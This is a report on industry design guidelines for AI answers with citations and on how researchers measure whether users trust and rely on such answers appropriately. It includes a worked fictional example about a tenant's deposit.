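# Design guidelines for AI-generated text with sources, and their effect on whether users trust it appropriately

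## Trust, reliance and how their fit to accuracy is measured

Several technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, IBM and Apple, publish guidelines for designing products that show the output of artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these guidelines aim to have users trust the output as much as its accuracy warrants, and no more. This aim is especially relevant to chatbots and search engines that give cited answers, meaning fluent prose with links to web pages. Readers can use the links to check an answer, but the links may also make it look well founded to readers who don't check. Researchers can test whether citations, explanations, uncertainty cues and warnings help people catch wrong answers or only change how trustworthy the answers look, but the findings depend a good deal on what they choose to measure.

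### How a system makes a cited answer, and how the citations fail

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can write an answer from patterns learned in training, without consulting any sources. A system that produces cited answers adds a search. According to Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models, the model first determines whether a web search could improve the answer to the user's question. If so, it generates and runs one or more search queries, processes the results and writes a response based on them. The response includes annotations containing the citations.

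These annotations are lists. One holds the address and title of each web page. Another gives the start and end positions of stretches of the generated text, with the numbers of the pages that go with each stretch. Google lets developers choose how to display this data, for example as a numbered mark after each sentence or as a row of links at the bottom. Other systems differ in when they find sources. *Citation Failure* (2025), a study of how language models cite documents, mentions "attribution-first" methods, which choose the evidence before writing, and "post-hoc" methods, which look for it afterwards. A post-hoc link points to a source that seemed to fit the sentence, which may not be the source the sentence came from.

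None of this guarantees that the page behind a link says what the sentence says. Sometimes there is no page. A language model can compose a plausible web address as fluently as any other text, and it may do so even with real search results to hand: *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of invented addresses in search-equipped systems at 3 to 13%. (A dead link does not prove invention. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in such systems, describes one citation to a source that went offline between the model's training and the test.)

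A real source that does not support the claim is harder for readers to detect than an invented one. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, calls the first problem misrepresentation and the second fabrication. A court opinion can share a proposition's vocabulary and factual setting without supporting it, and some of the study's test items cite the right case at the wrong page. Readers who click on such a citation find a genuine document on the right topic, and can find the error only by comparing the sentence with the cited passage. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 45.2% of citations in its test pointed to a real but wrong legal norm, and only 1.6% to a norm that does not exist.

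A claim may also have no source. If an answer has six sentences and four links, the reader can easily assume that the links support all six sentences.

A citation supports a sentence when the cited page says what the sentence says, but this does not make the sentence true. One case in *Verified Misguidance* accurately reports an unsuitable source. Some true sentences also have links that do not support them. In the measures below, a "wrong answer" is one whose claim is false, regardless of its citations.

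### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

The terms for describing users' trust in and reliance on such answers come from human-factors research on automation and predate chatbots. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, opens with accidents in which people trusted automation too much. Pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take manual control while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of the benefit.

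Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where there is uncertainty and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, which for a cited answer means accepting it and acting on it. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour, but other factors can interrupt this sequence. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or decide that the effort outweighs the benefit. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the converse example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

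Appropriate reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. The corresponding terms in the automation literature are misuse and disuse, which Lee and See take from Parasuraman and Riley (1997).

Trust calibration, which concerns attitudes, is the match between how much users trust a system's answers and how accurate those answers are. Lee and See trace the idea to Muir (1987) and to Lee and Moray (1994). They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They define resolution as how finely trust follows capability. When resolution is poor, a system can get much worse while its users' trust barely changes. Specificity concerns which part of a system users trust. For example, a user might reasonably trust a chatbot to summarise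 a page but doubt its choice of pages.

Users can have well-calibrated trust in a system and still not rely on it appropriately. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and a user who knows this accepts 80 of every 100 answers at random. The user's trust matches the system's accuracy exactly, but on average the user accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 16 of the 80 correct ones. The user therefore makes 68 right decisions, compared with 80 if they had accepted every answer.

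Researchers differ on what makes reliance "appropriate". Some automation researchers judged it by the joint performance of person and machine. By that standard, a person who is right 50% of the time should always rely on a machine that is right 99% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues accept this when errors are random and nobody can recognise them, but when errors follow a pattern that people can detect, they want reliance judged case by case. Cited answers should allow this because the reader can open the cited page and compare it with the answer, although finding an error in the page itself may take a further search.

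### Counting the wrong answers that people accept

If a researcher knows which answers are correct and records what users do with each one, two rates describe the result:

Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers shown

Underreliance = correct answers rejected ÷ all correct answers shown

An invented example shows why both are needed. A system gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and a company tests two designs for displaying them.

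| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 80) | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 78 |
| Underreliance | 12.5% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 90% |

A correct decision here means accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one. Users of design B make 78 correct decisions and users of design A make 76, but users of B also accept 18 of the 20 wrong answers, compared with 14 for A. Users of B make more correct decisions because they accept more answers overall, 94 rather than 84, and most answers are correct. They are no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A third design that led people to accept every answer unread would produce 80 correct decisions, more than either A or B, with overreliance of 100%.

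Schoeffer and colleagues supply a yardstick for this. If a system is right with probability *p*, and users accept a share *a* of its answers with no ability to distinguish right from wrong, the share of correct decisions to expect is

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

For design A, with *a* at 0.84 and *p* at 0.80, the formula gives 70.4%. Users of design A reach 76%, so their sorting helps somewhat. For design B, the formula gives 76.4% and users reach 78%, so the advantage from sorting falls from 5.6 percentage points to 1.6.

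Design B could still be the right choice, because someone who rejects a correct answer loses time or settles for something worse. Compared with design A, it leads users to reject six fewer correct answers and accept four more wrong ones. A is therefore better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That is surely true for a drug dose, but perhaps not for a recipe. The total number of correct decisions gives both errors equal weight, even though nobody decided that it should.

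Two interventions can also look equally effective by decision accuracy alone when they change reliance in opposite directions. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a system is right 70% of the time, and users initially accept half its recommendations and make 50% of their decisions correctly. Two different interventions each raise decision accuracy to 60%. With the first, users accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they accept 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct.

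*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI system that draws on more than one kind of input, with and without plain-language explanations, on human participants. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points under one form of the advice and 3.8 under another. These higher scores don't show that participants got better at catching errors. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

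Overreliance percentages from two studies are comparable only if both use the same denominator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, of which thirteen reported overreliance and eight underreliance. The formula in the review's appendix divides cases of overreliance by all decisions in which user and system at first disagreed, not by all wrong answers.

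Calculating any of these rates also requires knowing the right answers. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) makes this criticism of a related measure, whether a person and an AI system together outperform either alone. Researchers can compute it only afterwards, so users cannot use it to decide whether to accept the answer on the screen. The overreliance rate has the same limit: it can help a designer choose between layouts, but users have to judge the answer from what the layout shows.

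### Asking for the user's own answer first

A record of acceptances leaves one thing obscure. A user who accepts a correct answer may have weighed it well, or may have believed the same thing all along. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for two decisions. Participants answer on their own, see the system's advice, and answer again. Two measures follow:

Relative AI reliance = cases where a user who was wrong adopts correct advice ÷ all cases where the user was wrong and the advice correct

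Relative self-reliance = cases where a user who was right resists wrong advice ÷ all cases where the user was right and the advice wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a user who always told correct advice from incorrect advice would score 1 on each. The shortfall from 1 is underreliance in the first formula and overreliance in the second. Here, both count only cases in which the advice could have changed the user's mind. The two scores are kept as a pair rather than averaged.

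The researchers tested the measures on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI system was wrong about half of them, although it was 86% accurate on the full collection. One group saw only the system's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. With highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it. People became more willing to accept correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

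The method discards every case in which user and system agree from the start, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, reliance can't be inferred from agreement. Some of these cases matter for cited answers. If a person holds a false belief, asks about it and receives a wrong answer with links that confirm it, both formulas exclude that person, while the plain overreliance rate counts them as having accepted a wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis compare these conventions, and the studies in their review divide about evenly between them.

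People often ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer of their own. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI output arrives, and that asking for one may anchor people to their first guess. Yet 20 of the 22 studies in the review used a procedure of two or more steps. Most of the tasks also had a fixed right answer that participants could simply accept or reject. A cited answer of several paragraphs, however, may be right in most of its claims and wrong in one, and a reader can accept some claims and reject others. Raees and Papangelis regard measures for generated text as badly underexplored.

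### Why a trust questionnaire will not do instead

Questionnaires are much easier to use than these methods, because a researcher can ask people how far they trust an answer without establishing whether it was correct. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not necessarily reveal whether users rely appropriately. People may, for instance, express high trust in a system that agrees with them. In the hotel-review experiment, ratings alone would have missed the effect of highlighting words. Average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, but willingness to take correct advice rose by nine percentage points.

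The questionnaires also have problems. Researchers on human-AI interaction most often use a set of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Seven statements express trust and five express distrust, and they treated the two as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, and one system performed well while the other failed. The failures were obvious; the failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5000 and that the sky is brown.

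On the questionnaire, average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 out of 7 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it did not. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers clearly better than a model with one factor, though even the better model missed one of the study's criteria for good fit. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the negative wording of the distrust items might explain part of this split, but they still advise against combining all the items into one score. In their example, a person may trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust its scientific references enough to check them every time. That person is well calibrated in both cases, but a single average would put them in the middle of the scale, the same as someone with no opinion.

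The experiment could not test whether either score predicts what people do, because participants only watched and rated and had no advice to accept or refuse. The authors leave the link to reliance for later research. A brown sky is also a much more obvious error than a misattributed sentence in a plausible paragraph, so a scale that separates a good chatbot from an absurd one may not separate two designs whose errors both look reasonable.

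In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. This measure of behaviour includes following both right and wrong advice, so the ratings would predict appropriate reliance only if people also knew which advice to follow. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to give lower ratings. If that pattern holds for cited answers, a design that succeeds in getting people to read the sources could score lower on a questionnaire.

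## What the published guidelines say and how they were made

Microsoft, Google and Apple published guidelines for AI products in May and June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Most of their examples come from products that recommend, predict or classify, such as music apps, route planners and an app that identifies plants. IBM researchers later added a set for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) argues that the older guidelines leave gaps for such systems. The 2019 guidelines are still in use, so designers of AI-generated answers with sources have to work out how advice written for other kinds of products applies to them.

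### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out 18 short instructions, each with a sentence of clarification. It groups them by when they apply: at first use, during interaction, when the system is wrong, and over time. Microsoft's web page of the same name still lists all 18, with a library of examples and a workbook for deciding which ones a product needs.

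Many of the 18 have little to do with whether an answer is true. They cover matters such as when to interrupt the user and how to announce new features. Five bear on cited answers:

- Guideline 1: "Make clear what the system can do."
- Guideline 2: "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do." Users should understand how often it may make mistakes.
- Guideline 9: "Support efficient correction." Users should find it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong.
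- Guideline 10: "Scope services when in doubt." The system should ask for clarification, or do less, when it is uncertain about the user's goals.
- Guideline 11: "Make clear why the system did what it did." Users should be able to find out why the system behaved as it did.

Guideline 2 comes closest to trust calibration. A chatbot that tells users it can summarise web pages follows guideline 1. To follow guideline 2, it would also have to tell them how often its summaries contain errors. The researchers created the two guidelines by splitting a single instruction, "Set appropriate expectations". After they reworded both, five of the eleven experts they consulted still found them somewhat difficult to tell apart.

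Guideline 10 concerns doubt about what the user wants. For example, a phone keyboard offers three or four words rather than choosing one. If someone asks a chatbot who won the US Open, a chatbot following guideline 10 might ask whether they mean golf or tennis. The guideline doesn't cover cases where the system knows which one they mean but has poor evidence for its answer. An early draft included separate guidelines on telling users when to take control and on handing over to a human. The team found few examples of either in real products and merged both into guideline 10.

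Guideline 11 is about explaining why a system did what it did. A route planner follows it by labelling its chosen route as the fastest. But the reason a model produced a date is different from the evidence that the date is right, and a reader who wants to catch errors needs the evidence. None of the 18 guidelines mentions sources. A designer might add citations to follow guideline 11, but a link that the system found after writing a sentence can't show why it wrote that sentence.

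Amershi and colleagues also doubt that every product needs to give reasons. They cite earlier work suggesting that reasons may matter less where mistakes do little harm, such as in web search, and they note that a search engine that explained its rankings would help page owners manipulate them. That view of search fits a finished answer less well than a list of links, because users still had to choose and read a page from the list, whereas the system does both before it gives an answer.

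### Google and Apple on trust, confidence and sources

Google's *People + AI Guidebook* is much longer. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, counted 113 guidelines in its six chapters, against 59 in Apple's set. Google has revised the guidebook since 2019, and Weisz and colleagues cite a 2021 edition. The chapter on trust, Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, still draws its examples from apps that plan running routes or identify plants, and nothing in its reference list is later than 2019. (PAIR is Google's People + AI Research team.)

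Google PAIR defines trust as willingness to take a risk in the expectation of a benefit. Its first aim is calibration, which means that users know when to trust a prediction and when to apply their own judgement. Much of its advice is about telling users what the system lacks. In one example, a running app suggests an evening route. Google PAIR recommends a message saying that the app has no data on street lights, and advises against one that only tells the runner to be careful. The first message points to missing information that the runner may have. For an answer with citations, the same advice would favour a note that the search found nothing published this year over a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

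Explanations should also be more detailed when the stakes are higher. A navigation app doesn't need to explain its arrival time for a daily commute, but for a trip to an airport, it might show that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour. Google PAIR recommends partial explanations that cover whatever affects the user's trust and decision, rather than a full account of how the system works, which even its developers may be unable to give.

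Google and Apple are both wary of using numbers to show confidence, meaning how certain a model is of its output. Google PAIR describes four ways to show it: categories such as high, medium and low, a list of the likeliest alternatives, a percentage, or a graphic such as error bars. It advises designers to find out first whether any of these helps. Users may not know what to do differently at 85.8% than at 87%, and a misleadingly high figure may lead them to accept a result blindly. In guidance that was online in April 2024, Apple says that "97% match" beside a song in a music app doesn't give people enough information to help them choose, and advises translating such values into concepts people already understand. According to WWDC Notes' *Designing Great ML Experiences*, a summary of a 2019 Apple talk, an app should give a range of arrival times rather than the probability of arriving by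 six, and should ask for the user's help when its confidence is low.

This advice assumes the system has a useful confidence score to show. A plant classifier can attach one score to the label "poison oak", but a language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text. That probability measures how likely the wording is, so a false statement can score high.

When Google and Apple write about sources, they often mean the data or reasons behind a result rather than citations. Google PAIR's advice to "articulate data sources" refers to the data behind a prediction, such as the calendar a navigation app reads to work out when its user should leave. Apple uses "attribution" to mean a label that explains why a result appears, as when a bookshop app recommends thrillers "because you've read mysteries". It suggests using these labels to reduce the impact of mistakes and promote trust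 over time, among other purposes. AI Open Guidelines, a website that accompanies the 2020 comparison, also lists the instruction to keep attributions factual and based on objective analysis.

One piece of Google's advice resembles citation. To "jump-start initial trust" among new users, Google PAIR suggests pointing to third-party sources they already trust. In its example, a running app might begin by showing routes from the local parks department's website. Users then have a reason to trust those routes, but they learn nothing about the quality of the routes the app later generates itself. Links to well-known publications could similarly lead users to trust a cited answer without learning anything about its quality.

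Apple has since added guidance on generative AI. By October 2026, the contents list of its *Human Interface Guidelines* included separate pages titled "Generative AI" and "Machine learning". Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) links to the "Generative AI" page. In its documentation, Apple still tells developers to review the older "Machine learning" page before they build a feature with their own model.

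### Guidelines written for generative AI

Weisz and colleagues give two reasons for writing new guidelines. First, most earlier sets were for systems that classify things, while generative systems produce things and can respond differently each time to the same request. Second, some of Microsoft's guidelines are hard to apply to generative systems. One is to make clear what the system can do, which is difficult when the underlying model has abilities nobody planned. They add that the reason for an output may matter less to someone who only wants a good result. That is plausible for a picture, which users can judge by looking at it, but readers can't judge a factual claim just by reading it.

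The IBM set has six principles, each with four strategies. Designers should design responsibly, and design for mental models (users' own understanding of how a system works), appropriate trust and reliance, generative variability, co-creation and imperfection. The principle of appropriate trust and reliance is to help users decide when they should and should not rely on an output, by teaching them to be sceptical of inaccuracies, biases and other faults. Its strategies are:

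- "Calibrate trust using explanations." Designers should be clear from the start about what the system does well and badly. ChatGPT's introductory screen, which listed both abilities and limitations, is the example.
- "Provide rationales for outputs." The system should show its reasoning or identify the source materials behind the output. The example is the list of sources in Google Bard, the chatbot now named Gemini.
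- "Use friction to avoid overreliance." The design should slow people down at important decisions, for instance by offering several outputs, highlighting uncertainty, or having users decide for themselves before they see the system's output.
- "Signify the role of the AI." Users should know whether they are dealing with something like a tool or a partner, and which content a machine produced.

The second strategy makes IBM's set more directly relevant to cited answers than the 2019 guidelines are. But it treats a list of sources as a rationale, which is right only if the system actually used those sources. The example for the third strategy is Bard's display of several drafts, which Weisz and colleagues hope will encourage users to consider which is better. Three drafts take longer to read than one, but all three can repeat the same false claim.

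Several strategies under "design for imperfection" also apply. One is to make uncertainty visible with disclaimers, confidence levels where possible, and "I don't know" responses when confidence is low. This covers uncertainty about facts, which Microsoft's guideline 10 leaves out. Another is to evaluate outputs against measurable criteria, such as whether answers to customers are faithful to the source documents. That is close to what this report calls citation support.

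In March 2024, Microsoft published a review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*. Vorvoreanu had also worked on the 2019 guidelines. The review concentrates on overreliance and makes four recommendations to designers:

1. Be transparent about what the system can and cannot do, including the fact that the same request can produce different outputs.
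2. Provide explanations that help users assess whether an output is correct.
3. Convey the model's uncertainty, through wording or by highlighting doubtful parts of the output.
4. Use "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, automatic acceptance. A product might place a critical question beside a claim or show the model's criticism of its own answer.

The second recommendation corrects a weakness in guideline 11. Passi and colleagues distinguish explanations of why a system produced an output from explanations that help a person verify it. They borrow an example from Fok and Weld, in which a system determines whether there is a path through a maze. The user must solve the maze to check a simple "yes", but can check a drawn path almost at once. By the same reasoning, a citation that opens at the relevant passage should help more than a link to the top of a long report. The review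 also describes a study by Goyal and colleagues in which users agreed with 61% of wrong answers without extra background information and 47% with it.

Passi and colleagues attach a caveat to nearly everything they recommend. Users can find explanations convincing even when these contain contradictions or fabrications. A model's stated confidence does not accurately reflect whether it is right. Forcing functions add mental effort and may push people into underreliance. The review therefore advises against using every strategy at once, and recommends that designers test their choices on actual users doing relevant tasks. It says little about citations, except that explanations might point to related sources and that generative systems often fabricate the sources they cite.

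They also question judging each decision by whether the output was right, which they think works badly when an output is partly right or nobody knows the correct answer. They prefer to ask whether the system was expected to do better than the user, which is close to a standard some automation researchers used. That standard doesn't help much in comparing designs of cited answers, because a design that helped readers catch a usually accurate system's occasional errors would score no better for it.

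### How the companies developed and tested them

The Microsoft team documented its method in the most detail. It collected 168 possible guidelines from products, public articles and academic papers, and three of its members sorted them into 35 concepts. They then dropped concepts that were too vague to design for, such as "build trust", too specific, or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven team members each spent an hour looking for examples of the guidelines in products of their choice, 13 products in all. The team then merged, split and cut guidelines until it had 18.

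Next, 49 people who worked in or studied interaction design tried the guidelines on 20 popular products, among them two web search services. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists at a large software company, and eleven were interns from universities. Each person took one product and looked for places where it applied or violated each guideline. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 responses:

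| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| The product applies the guideline | 313 |
| The product violates the guideline | 277 |
| Neutral | 89 |
| The guideline does not apply to the product | 106 |

Amershi and colleagues describe guidelines 2 and 11, among others, as relevant but not widely implemented. One participant wrote of an online shop's recommendations, "I have no idea why this is being shown to me." Participants confused guideline 1 with guideline 2 five times and with guideline 11 eight times. The researchers reworded nine guidelines, and a panel of eleven experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

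Weisz and colleagues modelled their process on this one. They drew seven principles and 22 strategies from a literature review, then presented them at a workshop attended by about 50 people and in an internal guide that more than 1,000 IBM designers viewed. At that stage, "design for explanations" was a separate principle. After feedback, the team decided that explanation was only one way to achieve appropriate trust and reliance, and moved it under that heading.

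Eighteen IBM practitioners then tested the revised set on nine commercial products, including ChatGPT and Bard, and found 286 examples of the principles in use. The four who rated the trust principle as not relevant had all examined image or music generators. The researchers later ran workshops with two IBM teams, one improving an existing tool for testing prompts and the other planning a conversational research assistant. The teams came up with 46 and 56 design ideas. In a follow-up survey, fourteen of the eighteen practitioners rated the final wording, and the average clarity rating rose from 4.29 to 4.58 out of 5.

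Wright and colleagues found in 2020 that, of the three companies, only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines. Google PAIR lists academic references and says its guidebook also draws on dozens of Google user studies, whose details are proprietary. Apple gave neither references nor data, and Wright and colleagues conclude that its guidelines seem to rest entirely on Apple's own design experience.

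The work at Microsoft and IBM shows that designers can understand most of the guidelines, recognise them in real products and use them to generate ideas. Understanding matters because a designer who confuses guideline 2 with guideline 1 may list a product's features and think that the error rate is covered. But neither company's evaluation measured whether people who used the products became better at accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Later survey experiments tested Microsoft's guidelines with users.

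One of Microsoft's own examples shows that a product can follow a guideline without helping users judge how far to trust it. A participant judged that a music app clearly applied guideline 2 because it introduced songs with the words "we think you'll like". The phrase expresses some doubt, but an app that was wrong one time in twenty could use the same words as one that was wrong half the time. By this standard, an expert could approve a chatbot's permanent notice that it makes mistakes, although the notice doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt.

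The method also favours what experts can see, because Amershi and colleagues deliberately chose guidelines that people could evaluate by inspecting an interface. An expert can see in seconds that an answer has six links, but somebody has to read the six pages to find out whether they support the answer.

Some of the guidance tells designers to test with users, but the suggested tests measure different things. For confidence displays, Google PAIR offers four sample questions: how far users trust the recommendation, what would increase their trust, what they want to know about how the app reached it, and how satisfied they are with the explanation. None of the answers would show whether users had made the right decision. Passi and colleagues suggest comparing how well the user and system perform together with how well each performs alone. This test is demanding because users who accept everything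 the system produces can only match its performance.

### Where the sets agree and where they conflict

Wright and colleagues sorted the 2019 guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple into twelve categories. Google covered training data and models more than the others did. Microsoft devoted nearly 40% of its set to users' expectations and mental models. Apple had comparatively more on preventing errors, showing confidence and offering several options. The categories include errors, explainability and confidence, but none is devoted to the sources of an answer. The table below adds the two sets from 2024 and covers only the advice that matters most for cited answers. The Apple column covers its machine learning guidance.

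| | Amershi and colleagues (Microsoft) | Google PAIR | Apple | Weisz and colleagues (IBM) | Passi and colleagues (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities and limits | State what the system can do | State both before first use | Explain limits when people meet them | State both from the start | State both, and say that outputs vary |
| Chance of error | State how often mistakes occur | Show confidence only if tests show that it helps | Translate numbers into familiar terms | Show uncertainty; allow "I don't know" | Use wording or highlighting, after testing |
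| Reasons and sources | Give access to the reason | Explain in part; name the data used | Label why a result appears | Show reasoning or source materials | Help users verify; point to related sources |
| Correction | Make it easy | Let users correct and teach the system | Let people correct mistakes | Offer editing, regeneration and feedback | No recommendation |
| Prompting users to think | No guideline | Prompt a check when stakes are high or confidence is low | Ask for help when confidence is low | Add friction at key decisions | Add questions or self-criticism |

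All five sets of guidelines say that users should know a system's abilities or limits and have some explanation of its output. Only IBM's set treats the AI's role as a separate strategy, and only Google PAIR's suggests using people's trust in outside sources to build trust in the system. The two sets from 2024 go furthest in asking designers to discourage users from accepting output automatically, perhaps because a fluent paragraph is easier to accept without thought than a list of recommended songs.

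The guidelines conflict most sharply over why to show sources. Weisz and colleagues want systems to identify source materials so that users can calibrate their trust, while Google PAIR wants trusted sources displayed so that new users will trust the product sooner. A designer could follow both recommendations with the same row of links, but the links would help users calibrate their trust only if they opened them. Passi and colleagues' warning that explanations can increase overreliance applies here, but they do not say when a designer should leave the links out, and doing so would leave careful readers without a way to check the text.

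IBM advises designers to show a model's confidence when possible, while Google advises them to consider leaving it out if it might mislead. The two are compatible if the confidence score predicts errors well, since designers can then show it in a form that users understand. If it predicts them badly, a clearer display only communicates a bad estimate more effectively. Designers therefore need to know how well the score tracks accuracy before they choose between words, colours and percentages, and they can't get that information from interface guidelines.

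Slowing people down before they accept an answer conflicts only partly with ease of use. Microsoft's 2019 guidelines call for efficiency in starting, dismissing and correcting a service, and a product can make all three easy while still adding this friction. The friction delays users who would have accepted a correct answer anyway. Weisz and colleagues limit the delay by reserving friction for key decision points, and they consider trust and reliance most important where people use outputs in high-stakes work.

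Google's chapter also has two aims that can conflict. It tells designers to calibrate trust, but some of its headings are about establishing, growing and maintaining it. The two aims coincide when users trust a product less than it deserves. When they trust it too much, calibration means lowering their trust, which a company may be reluctant to do. Google PAIR argues, without citing a study, that users who learn a prediction could be wrong may trust that prediction less but eventually rely on the product more, because they were spared a disappointment. Wright and colleagues observe that the few large companies that control these guidelines may have incentives to emphasise different aspects of AI than the wider community would. They also describe many of the guidelines as aspirational, and call for research into how far the companies follow them in their own products.

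## Applying the guidelines to an answer with sources

A tenant moved out of a flat 35 days ago and is still waiting for her $1,000 deposit. She asks an AI tool when the landlord has to return it. The tool searches the web and answers in three sentences, two of them with links. The example and the law in it are fictional.

| Claim | Sentence in the answer | Linked page | What the page says | True? |
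|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days. | Government housing site | The same | Yes |
| Penalty | A landlord who misses the deadline owes you twice the deposit. | Tenants' association guide | A tribunal can order this if the landlord never registered the deposit | No |
| Address | The 30 days start when you give the landlord your new address in writing. | None | – | Yes |

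The landlord did register this deposit, and the tenant hasn't yet sent her new address. She should therefore accept the deadline and address claims, reject the penalty claim, send the address and expect $1,000 within 30 days. If she accepts all three claims, she makes two correct decisions but demands $2,000 when the landlord owes her $1,000. If she accepts only the claims with links, she makes one correct decision, because she still demands $2,000 and also never sends the address.

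To compare designs, suppose she needs a minute to open a page and find the relevant passage, ten seconds to read a passage displayed beside a claim, and three minutes to research a claim that has no source.

### The statement of abilities and limits

The tenant may see a line about the tool before she types anything. Microsoft's guidelines 1 and 2, on what a system can do and how well it can do it, apply to this line. The *HAX Design Library*, Microsoft's online collection of design patterns for its guidelines, suggests an "introductory blurb" for guideline 1 and gives examples from Copilot, the company's AI assistant, in Word and PowerPoint. One of the library's patterns for guideline 2 is to report how well the system performs, but it lists no product under that pattern.

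The simplest statement would be "This tool searches the web and links to its sources." It is accurate and takes the tenant a few seconds to read, but she may think it means that each linked page supports the sentence beside it. To follow guideline 2, the tool would have to add something like "About one link in ten does not support its sentence." The extra sentence takes a few more seconds to read, and the company has to measure the rate and keep it up to date.

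Most companies describe their citations in the first way. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, says it backs all its responses with citations from reputable news organisations, academic publications and other established sources. Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search* says that every response the chatbot Claude bases on a web search includes citations, so that users can easily verify the sources. Microsoft's *Bringing the best of AI search to Copilot* says that Copilot "shows you exactly where the information comes from". The announcement doesn't indicate how often this fails, so it falls short of Microsoft's own guideline 2.

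OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* covers the limits better. It warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open a source to check that it supports the answer. The tenant needs this advice for the penalty claim, but it is on a help page that she may never visit.

If such statements affect reliance, people who read that the tool links to its sources should accept the penalty claim more often than people who read no statement. Those who read the error rate should open more links and accept the penalty claim less often. A study would also have to check whether those who read the error rate still accept the deadline claim.

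### The standing warning

Google's help page about the AI summaries in its search results, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, includes the wording "AI responses may include mistakes." A permanent notice like this is another way to apply guideline 2, and IBM's principles also recommend disclaimers. Reading it takes the tenant about two seconds, and probably less once she has seen it many times.

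The warning applies equally to all three claims, so it gives her no reason to check the penalty claim first. Checking all three would take her five minutes, because she would have to open both pages and research the address claim. Google also suggests asking several versions of the question. Each version gives her another answer to read, and if the tool finds the same tenants' guide, it may leave out the same condition again.

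If the deposit tool followed the advice in Google's guidebook to name what is missing, it would write "No source found for the rule about your new address." The tenant could read this in a few seconds and would know what to research. But the tool can only flag gaps it detects. The penalty claim is false but has a link, so the tool would not flag it, and the note would direct the tenant to the address rule, which is true.

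Warnings can also depend on the topic. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that for many "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where the quality of information is critical, AI Overviews tell people when to verify the information or consult an expert. A question about a withheld deposit could well be such a query. This warning is better timed than a permanent one, since people won't see it when they ask about recipes, but it still covers the whole answer.

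A general warning will probably lower people's trust ratings and reduce their acceptance of true and false claims by similar amounts. A warning about a specific claim will probably mainly change how people treat that claim. An experiment can separate these two effects only if each answer contains both true and false claims.

### Where the links go

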